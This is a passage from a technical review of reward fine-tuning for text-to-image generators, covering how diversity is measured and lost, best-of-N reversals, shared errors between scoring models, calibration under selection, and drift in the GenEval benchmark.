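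The score also depends on the kernel, the function that converts vectors into similarities. Squaring every similarity leaves the order of the pairs unchanged, but it raises the Vendi score of the four images with s = 0.9 from 1.4 to 1.8. Sample size has a larger effect. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the Vendi score is 2.9 for 4 images, 7.1 for 16 and 19.4 for 100. Dividing by the number of images doesn't remove the problem, because the score grows more slowly than the number of images. Reference-based measures also depend on sample size, and Räisä and colleagues found that many of them were still changing at around 10,000 data points.

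No single measure is best under all these conditions. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items, varying the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them, and how different the categories were. On natural text, graph entropy did best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Mean pairwise distance did worse, by an amount that depended on the encoder, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. They did not test images, and their sets were far larger than the handful of pictures a user sees for one prompt.

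### Do the measures agree with people?

People also struggle to judge variety when nobody specifies what should vary. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed annotators pairs of image sets for which the correct answer was known. For example, one set might contain roses in eight colours, making it more varied in colour, while the other might contain eight kinds of red flower, making it more varied in species.

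When the question did not name an attribute, annotators matched the intended answer only 30.0% of the time with sets of four images and 26.7% with sets of eight, about what guessing would give. Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 82.5% and 53.3%, respectively. For sets of eight, also asking annotators to count the attribute's different values before answering raised accuracy to 77.9%.

Albuquerque and colleagues then used the counting method to compare five image generators on 86 pairs of concept and attribute, such as the colour of an apple. The annotators agreed closely. With the better encoders, the Vendi score matched people's judgement of which of two image sets was more varied about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This excludes pairs of sets that people judged equally varied. Agreement rose to about 80% on the quarter of comparisons in which people's counts differed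 by more than four. The score can therefore detect a severe collapse fairly reliably but is much less useful for small differences.

Overall, the choice of encoder made little difference, though image-only encoders did best on the easier comparisons. Encoders that also took a question about the attribute had no consistent advantage. Changing the question to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" barely changed their results, so they evidently made little use of the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general vision-language model, did better on the sets with known answers. When asked to count the attribute's values, it was more accurate than the human annotators.

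Wang, Nitzan and colleagues tested the distances behind these measures. They showed people three images and asked which differed most in a named aspect, such as lighting or pose. LPIPS agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 46.2% of the time, and DreamSim did so 50.5% of the time. A second annotator agreed 67.5% of the time, and guessing would give 33.3%. The researchers chose images that differed in several ways at once, which makes the task hard for a measure that gives one overall distance. TPIPS, which they trained on such judgements, came within 3 percentage points of the second annotator.

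Two smaller studies report closer agreement with people, but on easier or more selective comparisons. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), 25 people judged which picture in each of 22 pairs had less similar faces. The average similarity between face vectors correlated at 0.91 with their choices. Each pair compared an ordinary generator with one designed to produce distinct faces, so the differences were probably obvious.

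*RA-ClipScore* (2026) asked 29 people which of two sets of nine images was closer in diversity to nine training images. An attribute-based measure called R-SaD correlated perfectly with the majority's choices, and another, RA-CLIPScore, had a correlation of 0.6. But the researchers used R-SaD to choose the models for each comparison, favouring cases where it already showed a difference.

### A rule for reporting variety

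A defensible report gives the Vendi score for each prompt, computed from a fixed number of images that pass a check for quality and prompt match, along with the share of images that passed. The score should use features unrelated to the reward. The base model should be scored the same way, with the same prompts, sampling settings and encoder, and every image should start from fresh random noise. In the example with four layouts, both generators would then score 4, with pass rates of 80% for the base model and 100% for the trained one, correctly showing that training removed failures and kept the layouts.

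The generators being compared must have equal numbers of images after the check as well as before it, because otherwise one with a higher pass rate would get a higher Vendi score from its larger sample. The check should not use the reward or a closely related one. A separate threshold for each prompt is sensible, since Khanuja and colleagues found that VQAScore varies widely between prompts even under ordinary sampling.

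*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds quality into the Vendi score. Separate quality and diversity scores are more informative for detecting over-optimisation, because a combined score could stay level while quality rises and diversity falls.

Filtering images by quality before measuring diversity can introduce its own bias. A quality model that scores photographs higher than paintings might reject every painting, making a varied generator look less diverse than it is. Publishing the unfiltered score too and having people inspect a sample of the rejected images would expose this bias.

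Style, demographics and any other attribute that matters each need a separate count. Counting the styles in the whole set helps with comparisons across prompts, because general image features may mostly reflect the change of subject. When the measured difference is small, people should compare the sets without knowing which generator made them. Before they compare, they should be told which attribute to look at and asked for a count.

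## How much variety is lost in practice, and when is none lost?

Reward fine-tuning has roughly halved the measured variety of a generator's images in some experiments and left it almost unchanged in others. The largest losses occurred when reinforcement learning changed the generator's weights and raised a preference score by a large amount. Most, but not all, of the cases with little loss involved a smaller gain in score or a method that left the generator's weights unchanged.

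### Losses within a prompt

In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) on 45 common animals and SD3.5-M on more complex scenes, with PickScore or HPS v2 as the reward. They then generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts, using the same random seeds for every model. The table, calculated from the published averages, shows how much of the base model's diversity disappeared after ordinary GRPO training.

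| Generator and reward | DreamSim | CLIP | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, PickScore | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| SD1.5, HPS v2 | 43% | 59% | 48% |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 42% | 54% | 50% |
| SD3.5-M, HPS v2 | 40% | 33% | 54% |

The DreamSim and CLIP columns use the squared distance between image vectors. Halving a squared distance shortens the distance itself by only 29%, so a 50% loss doesn't mean that half the kinds of picture have gone. The base models' Vendi scores are 79 and 73. A set of 40 images can't score above 40, so these scores must come from images pooled across several prompts. They may therefore reflect similarity between prompts as well as within them.

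Neither distance is fully independent of these CLIP-based rewards, and some of the lost variety may have come from failed images. But the sample pictures also show a real loss, with the same breeds, poses and backgrounds recurring after training.

Recall, measured against the base model's images, fell much further, to between 0.20 and 0.29 on SD1.5 and 0.07 on SD3.5-M. These figures exaggerate the loss of variety, because any change in the look of the images seems to lower recall, even if variety doesn't fall. The sampling method CADS, for example, had a recall of only 0.66 to 0.70, although its images were more varied than the base models' on all three measures in the table.

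Liu, Li and colleagues also tested whether a high score requires such large losses. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 recovered only 3% to 10% of the lost DreamSim diversity. Their own method, DRIFT, did better by changing three parts of the training:

- It generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains on a closely similar half, which leaves out outliers.
- It adds noise to the prompt's vector during training, so that each prompt produces a wider range of images.
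- It gives each image a bonus for its average DreamSim distance from the others in its group.

DRIFT lost 23% to 31% of DreamSim diversity, compared with 40% to 49% for ordinary GRPO, and reached a higher reward in all four settings. Much of the diversity loss under GRPO was therefore avoidable at the reward it reached. However, DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances, so that measure favours it. Its advantage over GRPO was 9 to 25 percentage points on DreamSim but only 6 to 13 on the CLIP measure and the Vendi score.

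The paper includes a proof that the diversity bonus leaves the best possible policy unchanged. Such a proof normally requires the bonus function to be zero at the final step, but here the whole bonus is the diversity of the finished image. The bonus therefore changes what training aims for, which is probably why it helps.

### When different requests give the same look

A trained generator can also lose the ability to vary its images when prompts ask it to. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark that measures this with 800 prompts for each of four aspects: faces, artistic styles, layouts and tonal qualities such as brightness. A prompt might specify a person's age, ethnicity and eyebrows, or one of 27 styles of painting.

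Face similarity is the average cosine similarity between face vectors, so a lower value means more varied faces. Style coverage estimates the share of a collection of real paintings that are the closest match to at least one generated image. Layout variety is 1 minus the average overlap between the positions of objects in different images. Tonal spread is the sum of the standard deviations of saturation, brightness and contrast. Only the layout measure compares images made from the same prompt, while the other three test whether different prompts still produce different images.

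Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 using two reinforcement-learning methods (DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO) and two methods that follow the scorer's gradient (SRPO and their own D²-Align). The last row of the table shows the results of using Flow-GRPO to train on HPS v2.1 and CLIP together.

| Training | HPS v2.1 | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
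| None (base model) | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| Flow-GRPO, with CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |

Flow-GRPO trained on HPS alone lost 75% of the base model's style coverage, 59% of its tonal spread and 31% of its layout variety. Human evaluators also favoured the base model over Flow-GRPO. Twenty of them compared sets of images from five models and chose the set that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the base model 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose the base model 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%.

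SRPO and D²-Align lost little or no variety, but they trained for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for the reinforcement-learning methods. Steps of different methods aren't equivalent, so the score each method reached is a better guide to how hard it optimised. SRPO ended with a lower HPS score than the base model, so its results don't show that a generator can raise HPS without losing variety.

D²-Align is better evidence because it raised HPS to 0.343 while matching or beating the base model on all four measures. Flow-GRPO reached the same HPS score when its reward included CLIP, but it lost 26% of style coverage, 23% of tonal spread and 10% of layout variety. The HPS score therefore can't explain the whole difference between the methods.

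D²-Align changes the reward. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the HPS score of an overly glossy picture. Instead of choosing such words by hand, they learned a single vector b and used it to adjust the scorer's text vector e for every prompt:

e₊ = normalise(e + b), e₋ = normalise(e − b)

adjusted e = e₋ + 1.5 (e₊ − e₋)

For a small b, the result is roughly e + 2b, so the reward includes a bonus for images whose vectors point along b. Chen and colleagues found b by raising the adjusted score of images from the frozen generator, then fixed b and trained the generator on the adjusted score. They describe this as removing the scorer's bias. Since they fitted b to the base model's images, the bonus may also work by pulling the generator back towards its original look.

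### Losing the subject and losing the variety

Some of the decline on DivGenBench reflects a failure to follow the prompt. A generator that returns its usual glossy colour picture when asked for black and white has become both less varied and less accurate. In the same experiment, Flow-GRPO's GenEval score fell from 0.663 to 0.517.

Kang and colleagues distinguish "semantic collapse", in which the content of images becomes unrecognisable, from "diversity collapse", in which images become too similar. They detect semantic collapse by a fall in scores that depend on the prompt, such as ImageReward and PickScore, and diversity collapse using LPIPS and DreamSim. They trained SD1.5 on an aesthetic predictor and, separately, on HPS v2, with three random seeds each.

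On the aesthetic reward, the gradient methods ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but their prompt alignment and diversity fell sharply. DDPO never reached a comparable aesthetic score, so any advantage it had in diversity could come from weaker optimisation.

A model can lose variety without losing content, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues' PickScore run produced repeated faces, which a prompt-matching score would not detect. When Khanuja and colleagues trained only for variety, the images lost content, which a diversity measure would not detect.

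### A method that kept almost all of its variety

Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, report almost no loss. They used SDXL-Turbo, a generator that can make a picture in one step, and never changed its weights. Instead, they trained a second network to adjust the starting noise. Given noise z and a prompt, this network predicts a correction μ, and the program forms

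z′ = z + 0.3 μ + 0.2 ε

where ε is fresh random noise. It then rescales z′ to the length of z and gives it to the generator. A penalty proportional to |μ|² discourages large corrections. Kim and colleagues prove that a multiple of the average |μ|² is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the corrected noise and ordinary noise, so the penalty limits how far the method can drift.

They tested the method, LeNO, on 100 new prompts with eight starting noises each. After 800 training steps, the results were as follows.

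| Reward | Gain in that reward | LPIPS diversity kept | DINO diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 0.06 | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| PickScore | 0.47 | 101.2% | 99.5% |
| ImageReward | 0.23 | 104.9% | 105.5% |

Neither measure fell below 97.7% of its starting value at any checkpoint. Each model also scored higher on the two rewards it wasn't trained on, and two separate measures of image quality improved. There is no sign in these numbers that the network exploited a flaw in one scorer.

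The aesthetic score rose by only 0.06, so this result is weak evidence that strong optimisation can preserve variety. In another of Kim and colleagues' tests, choosing the best of 800 ordinary images raised the score by 0.375. If the scores for a prompt are normally distributed, keeping the better of two images would raise it by about 0.06. The PickScore gain corresponds to keeping the best of about eight, so it is more interesting that no variety was lost there. These conversions are rough because the two tests have different baselines.

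The method's limited scope probably also helps preserve variety. Each image still comes from its own starting noise, and the generator's weights stay frozen. Training compares 32 variations on the same starting noise, so an image is rewarded for scoring higher than similar images. A low-scoring layout can therefore improve without competing against a higher-scoring layout from different noise.

DanceGRPO also starts each group from shared noise, and in the FLUX experiment it lost less variety than Flow-GRPO on all four measures at nearly the same HPS score. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so this only suggests that shared noise helps preserve variety. A method with limited reach can still lose variety. When Kim and colleagues applied LeNO to a generator of protein structures, the share of usable designs rose from 15% to 31%, but the average similarity between structures also rose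 slightly, from 0.34 to 0.38.

Short training may explain part of the result. The listed training configuration runs for 5,000 steps, but the diversity figures stop at step 800 because the aesthetic run was the shortest. If a network kept improving its reward, it might eventually map many different starting noises to similar outputs.

The choice of measure is a less likely explanation. DINO has no direct connection to the three rewards, and LPIPS has detected clear losses in other experiments. But both measures only compare images for the same prompt, so they might not fall if LeNO gave every prompt the same polished look. LPIPS can also rise simply because images gain fine detail, although the rise in DINO diversity under ImageReward suggests that more than texture changed.

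LeNO also preserved the rare high-scoring images. For all three rewards, the best of 50 LeNO images scored higher on average than the best of 800 ordinary ones, a test that generators fail when they lose such images.

### Where best-of-N curves cross

Wang and Ying compared base and trained generators by sampling up to 128 images per prompt from each and plotting the expected best score against the number of images. If the trained model's lead shrinks as that number grows, its best images have improved less than its typical ones.

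To see why, let Q(u) be the score at rank u, so that a share u of the model's images for a prompt score below it. As in the earlier analysis of best-of-N selection, the rank of the best of N images has density N u^(N−1), which statisticians call the Beta(N,1) distribution. The expected best-of-N score is therefore

B_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du

Subtracting the base model's formula from the trained model's and averaging over prompts gives the trained model's advantage:

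A_N = ∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) · N u^(N−1) du

Here ΔQ(u), the quantile lift, is the average difference between the two models' scores at the same rank. Every rank counts equally at N = 1, but at N = 128 the average rank under the Beta distribution is 0.992, so the result depends almost entirely on the top few per cent of scores.

If ΔQ(u) = 0.2 − 0.25u, the trained model is better at the bottom 80% of ranks and worse at the top 20%. Its advantage is 0.2 − 0.25 · N/(N+1), which is 0.075 for a single image, zero at N = 4 and −0.048 at N = 128. Someone who tested one image per prompt would see only the improvement.

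The curves crossed this way on GenEval2, a set of 800 prompts with many objects, attributes and relations. A vision-language model answers a question about each part of the prompt, and the image's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct answers. The table compares SD3.5-M with the official Flow-GRPO version, which its developers trained on the older GenEval, and with Wang and Ying's method, QUPO.

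| N | SD3.5-M | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.373 | 0.384 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

Flow-GRPO's lead disappeared at about N = 30. Three other training methods also started ahead of SD3.5-M and ended behind it. UniGRPO, a related method for the multimodal model BAGEL, was behind its base model by N = 4. On simple prompts, training helped single images a lot, but the benefit mostly disappeared at large N. On the most complex prompts, it hardly helped single images, and all four trained versions of SD3.5-M were behind the base model at N = 128.

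The other two tasks gave different results. For text rendering, the trained models stayed ahead on 800 difficult prompts, but their lead kept shrinking. That task's score can't exceed 1, so some of the shrinkage would occur even if training didn't harm the best images. A ceiling doesn't explain the GenEval2 reversal, though, because it can't by itself make one model overtake another. For human preference, models trained on PickScore kept a nearly constant lead when HPS v2 scored their images on new prompts.

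### Training for the best of several images

QUPO, short for Quantile Utility Policy Optimization, adds the best-of-N scores to the training objective. Instead of maximising B₁, the average score of a single image, it maximises a weighted sum:

Σ from k = 1 to T of k^α · B_k

For each k, QUPO calculates an image's advantage as the average best score over groups of k that include it, minus the average best score over groups of k that don't. It then multiplies each advantage by k · k^α and adds the results. Wang and Ying used T = 16 and α = −0.5 for SD3.5-M.

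If four images score 0.26, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32, ordinary GRPO reinforces the top two, with advantages of 0.45 and 1.34. For k = 2, the advantages are −0.013, −0.013, 0 and 0.027, so only the best image is reinforced. Larger values of k also concentrate reinforcement on the top image, while the k = 1 term still rewards a good average.

With QUPO, SD3.5-M improved on single images and stayed ahead of the base model up to N = 128, where its lead was only 0.015. On ConceptMix, another benchmark of complex prompts, the two scored about the same at N = 128 (0.856 and 0.854), while Flow-GRPO scored 0.823. QUPO's lead over Flow-GRPO at large N is therefore clearer than its lead over the base model.

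Stopping Flow-GRPO earlier did not prevent the reversal. The official version scored 0.95 on the original GenEval, while QUPO scored 0.88. To check whether QUPO had simply optimised less, Wang and Ying tested an earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint that also scored 0.88, and it fell behind the base model by N = 4. They also ran QUPO with T = 1, which restores the ordinary objective. That version led at N = 1 and trailed at N = 128, which supports the view that aiming only at single-image scores contributes to the problem.

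### Does a weaker upper tail mean less variety?

The main GenEval2 results use the same score to pick each image and to evaluate it. The base model could then win at large N because its more varied output includes more images that the scorer overrates. To test this, Wang and Ying used Qwen3.5 to pick the images and InternVL3.5 to judge them, and Flow-GRPO still fell behind the base model. But both models are vision-language models, and Bhatnagar found that such judges pass wrong images more often when a similar model has selected them. People would need to rate the winning images to confirm the reversal.

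The constant lead on preference scores calls for similar caution. PickScore and HPS v2 have similar origins, so they may overrate the same look. If training gives every image that look, all the HPS v2 scores can rise together and the lead will persist. The overlap is only partial, since Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS didn't consistently raise PickScore. Still, Liu, Li and colleagues measured a 42% loss of DreamSim diversity when they trained SD3.5-M on PickScore. A steady lead in a best-of-N curve therefore doesn't guarantee that variety has survived.

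A generator can also lose its best images without its pictures looking more alike. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. The base model gets 60% of its images right on easy prompts and 2% on hard ones, while the trained model gets 90% and 0.5%. With one image per prompt, the trained model is right 45% of the time and the base model 31%. With 128 images per prompt, a perfect picker would find a correct image for 96% of prompts using the base model but only 74% using the trained model, even though the trained model's wrong images could be as varied as they were before training.

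The average LPIPS distance between images for the same prompt fell from 0.698 for SD3.5-M to 0.576 for Flow-GRPO, a loss of 17%. Bhatnagar likewise counted 3.1 distinct images among 32 after training, down from 4.3. QUPO also had a lower average distance than the base model, at 0.645, but a higher best-of-128 score. Wang and Ying conclude that lost variety can accompany lower top scores but doesn't determine them. Their LPIPS averages cover all 128 images for each prompt, correct and incorrect, so they can't show how much variety remains among the correct ones.

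## How can a rising score be checked independently?

Wang and Ying used HPS v2 to check generators trained on PickScore. They found a steady lead, but it was hard to interpret because both scorers may overrate the same look. Any check by a second model has this problem to some degree. The check is less useful the more the two models share errors on the images that optimisation produces.

### Scorers with a common ancestor

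HPS v2 and PickScore both started from the same large CLIP model, ViT-H/14, according to the noise-optimisation paper *ReNO* (2024). The LAION aesthetic predictor, which many of the experiments above used, is a small network on top of CLIP's image features. ImageReward, VQAScore and HPSv3 started from other models. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that PickScore tracks visual appeal much more than the details of the prompt, and attributes this partly to CLIP's poor handling of how objects and attributes combine. HPS v2 probably inherited this weakness too.

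A simple model shows how much a shared error can distort a check. Suppose two scores each consist of merit with a variance of 1, an error common to both with a variance of 1, and a private error with a variance of 2, all independent and normally distributed. Each score then has a correlation of 0.5 with merit, as in the earlier example without exploits. If the first score S picks the best of N images, any other measure Y rises on average by

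cov(Y, S) / sd(S) · m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. At N = 16, the first score rises by 3.5, the second by 1.8 and merit by 0.9. Half of the second score's rise is therefore shared error. If the two scorers had no error in common, the second score would rise by 0.9, exactly as much as merit.

A fall in a related score is more informative than a rise, because shared errors push both scores up. When Kim and Sim's gradient training raised HPS v2.1 while other scores fell, the decline was a credible warning even though some of those scores came from the same family.

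The clearest evidence that shared pretraining matters comes from language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a model that differed only in their random seed, then turned each copy into five scorers, again varying only the seed. All 25 scorers were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when one scorer picked the best of several responses, scorers from the same pretrained copy rated its choice higher than scorers from the other copies did. This gap persisted in larger models.

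Two scorers from different copies also chose different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. They agreed even less when reinforcement learning optimised one of them. A judge that starts from the same pretrained model as the picker is therefore not independent, even if it was trained on separate preference data. Different pretraining doesn't guarantee independence either, since Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that all the scorers shared, such as high ratings for wordy replies that did not answer the question.

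There is little direct evidence of shared error among image scorers. *Seeing Through Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between ImageReward and an aesthetic score, on pictures people had preferred and artificially distorted versions of them. Heavy blur or noise would lower almost any score, so the correlation may be weaker among ordinary generated images. The correlation also includes agreement about real quality that both scorers detect. Measuring shared error requires human ratings of the same images, and a literature search found no such measurement for PickScore and HPS v2.

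Related scorers can also give conflicting results. In the same paper, one aesthetic predictor gave a fine-tuned version of SDXL the higher score in only 35% of comparisons, while another aesthetic predictor, with a different image encoder, did so in 53%. ImageReward, HPS v2 and PickScore gave it the higher score in 15% to 30%. Someone who had used only the second aesthetic predictor would have missed the decline.

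Xu and colleagues compared an optimised score with human judgment. They used three scorers to choose the best of 64 images, then asked people to compare the choices with baseline images.

| Picker | ImageReward score | Human win rate against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.11 | – |
| HPS | 0.63 | 67.2% |
| PickScore | 0.70 | 72.2% |
| ImageReward | 1.34 | 73.3% |

Selecting images with ImageReward raised the ImageReward score about twice as much as selecting them with PickScore, but the two methods had almost equal human win rates. People preferred the selected images to the baseline for all three selection methods, so the rise in ImageReward reflected a real improvement, though it greatly exaggerated the advantage of selecting with ImageReward over PickScore.

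### Why selection can invalidate a tested judge

A judge's accuracy on random images may not hold for images chosen by a picker, even if the judge itself doesn't change. Suppose the judge passes 5% of wrong images with obvious faults and 60% of those with subtle ones. If a fifth of all wrong images have subtle faults, it passes 16% of wrong images. If the picker rejects most of the obvious failures and three-fifths of the remaining wrong images have subtle faults, the judge passes 38% of them. Bhatnagar's vision-language judge made this kind of error, while the detector judge made the opposite one.

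Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate What You SHIP*, describe a second problem. When a system is allowed to return no image, selection changes which prompts receive an image as well as which image each prompt receives. In their main experiment, the program generated up to 16 images per prompt with FLUX.1-dev and returned the first to pass a threshold, or nothing if none passed.

For a prompt whose images each pass with probability a, the chance of returning an image is

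1 − (1 − a)^N

Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a = 0.5, and half are hard, with a = 0.05. Among images that pass, 10% are wrong on easy prompts and 60% on hard ones. If each prompt gets one attempt, 14.5% of the passing images are wrong, because only one in 11 comes from a hard prompt. With 16 attempts per prompt, nearly every easy prompt and 56% of hard prompts get a passing image. Hard prompts now supply 36% of the returned images, and 28% of returned images are wrong. The error rate has almost doubled without any exploit or change in the scorer.

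Yin and colleagues tested this on the 800 prompts of GenEval2, using half to calibrate the threshold and half to evaluate it. They defined an image's risk as 1 minus its GenEval2 score and aimed to keep average risk at or below 0.30. Qwen2.5-VL calculated the risk used to decide whether an image passed, and a newer model, Qwen3-VL, calculated the risk of the returned images. Their method, SHIP, sets the threshold by running the entire procedure on the calibration prompts and measuring the risk of the images it returns.

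| Data used to set the threshold | Threshold | Prompts that got an image | Risk of returned images (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,400 individual images | 0.450 | 57.3% | 0.310 (0.267–0.355) |
| One image per prompt | 0.322 | 47.3% | 0.196 (0.156–0.239) |
| The whole procedure (SHIP) | 0.244 | 43.8% | 0.162 (0.125–0.203) |

The drop from 0.310 to 0.162 overstates the selection effect. The first method treats 16 images of the same prompt as independent evidence, which makes the calibration look more certain than it is and allows a looser threshold. Using one image per prompt removes about three-quarters of the difference. The interval around 0.310 also includes the target of 0.30, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that the first threshold broke the limit.

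Holding the threshold at 0.450 gives better evidence. Individual images that passed had an average risk of 0.211, compared with 0.310 for the returned images. The change in the mix of prompts added 0.108 to the risk, while the choice of image within each prompt changed it by −0.009, which is indistinguishable from zero. But both models come from the Qwen family and answered the same questions, so Qwen3-VL may have missed faults that Qwen2.5-VL also missed.

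In a version with four attempts per prompt, SHIP's measured risk was 0.172 under InternVL3, a model from another family, compared with 0.147 under Qwen3-VL. Two annotators also checked the images returned with 16 attempts against every part of each prompt, and a further review settled their disagreements. With the first threshold, 38% of returned images (about 87 of 229) were flawed, meaning at least one part was wrong or uncertain, compared with 28% (about 49 of 175) under SHIP. SHIP therefore returned about 38 fewer flawed images, but also about 16 fewer good ones. Any stricter threshold would have had a similar effect to some degree, so the human check confirms that quality improved but doesn't isolate the benefit of calibrating the whole procedure.

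A system can also raise its average score by declining more prompts, without improving the generator. Under a single SHIP threshold, 5% of prompts with nine or ten parts received an image, compared with 66% of those with three or four. A score from a system that can decline prompts is hard to interpret without the share of prompts it answered.

### A judge that becomes outdated

A score can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure even when nobody optimises it, because new generators produce images unlike those researchers used to validate the scoring model. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) call this benchmark drift in *GenEval 2*. They collected more than 23,000 human annotations of images that eight generators produced from the original GenEval prompts. The table shows the percentage of images that GenEval and people each marked correct.

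| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human judgment for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It also ranked Gemini below Qwen-Image and BAGEL, although people rated Gemini highest. When a language model first expanded the prompts, people marked as correct 94.8% to 96.7% of the images from FLUX.1-dev, BAGEL, Qwen-Image and Gemini, while GenEval gave 79.6% to 87.2%. GenEval therefore understated how close these generators were to getting every prompt right.

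When GenEval first appeared, its results matched human judgements on 83% of images. It recognises objects with a detector trained on COCO, a collection of photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When BAGEL produced a dining table that looked different, the detector labelled it a bench and GenEval marked the image as incorrect.

*EPIC* (2026) provides later evidence of the same problem. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval had rejected and judged 190 (84%) correct. The audit did not include images that GenEval had passed, and the reviewer was itself a model.

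Drift resembles extremal Goodhart because in both, images move outside the range where the score was reliable. Here the score became too low instead of too high, so exploitation of GenEval can't be the main explanation. But the drift makes exploitation possible. GenEval rejected enough correct images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to put its score 7.4 points below the human figure. Training could therefore raise the score by at least that much by making correct images look more like COCO photographs, without getting any more prompts right.

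Vision-language judges drift too. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version separated correct from incorrect images well for generators older than itself, but less well for newer generators. Soft-TIFA, the method GenEval2 uses, reduced this decline by asking a separate question about each part of the prompt.

A Soft-TIFA score still isn't the percentage of images that are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 on average, but people found that only 31.0% of its images satisfied the whole prompt. The difference was smaller for Qwen-Image (33.8 against 26.8), so subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't correct them. Researchers need to compare the judge's scores with human ratings again whenever the generator changes substantially, including after reward fine-tuning.

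### What each kind of check can detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer from the same family | Errors specific to the optimised scorer, such as fragile pixel patterns | Errors inherited from the shared encoder, and looks that both scorers favour |
| Scorer from a different family | Some of those inherited errors | Faults that most scorers overlook, such as warped objects, and tastes common to their annotators |
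| Question-answering judge | Missing objects and wrong colours, counts or positions | Anything the questions leave out, and faults that a similar picker also overlooked |
| Blind human comparison | Visible faults and loss of appeal, including kinds nobody anticipated | Small differences in a small sample, and loss of variety when people see one image per prompt |

None of the automatic checks in this table measures variety, so that requires the separate tests described earlier.

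Question-answering judges can miss unwanted additions to an image. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, for example, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference score and a checklist of questions about whether the image contained what the prompt requested. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, but the trained generator added a solid wooden horse. An extra object can make a requested concept easier to recognise, and a checklist that covers only what is present doesn't penalise the addition.

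Capable judges reached opposite conclusions when each compared a trained generator's images with the base model's on 1,000 prompts. The Arena reward is a scorer trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images from different models. The Ideogram 4 runs also included a reward for accurate text.

| Generator and reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
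|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev, Arena reward only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev, PickScore only | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Ideogram 4, Arena reward and checklist | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| Ideogram 4, PickScore and checklist | 52.4% | 45.1% |

In all four rows, one judge favoured the trained generator and the other favoured the base model. Most of these disagreements are too large to be explained by the limited number of prompts. Ban and colleagues had also used Gemini to choose the best checkpoint from each FLUX.2-dev run, so Gemini's win rates for that model are probably slightly too high.

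The reliability of model judges also depends on the prompts. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) reports that they agreed with human preferences only 47% to 66% of the time on prompts from the WISE benchmark, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o graded Hong and colleagues' trained generators on the same benchmark. Averages over many images can be more reliable than single comparisons, but only if the judge's errors don't consistently favour one generator.

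Ban and colleagues used blind human votes as their final check. On Arena, their best version of FLUX.2-dev, trained with a more elaborate combination of rewards, reached an Elo rating of 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the base model. This 69-point lead implies that people would prefer the trained model in about 60% of direct comparisons. Its win rate with the two model judges was between 57% and 66%, so the human votes and the model judgements both favoured the trained model.

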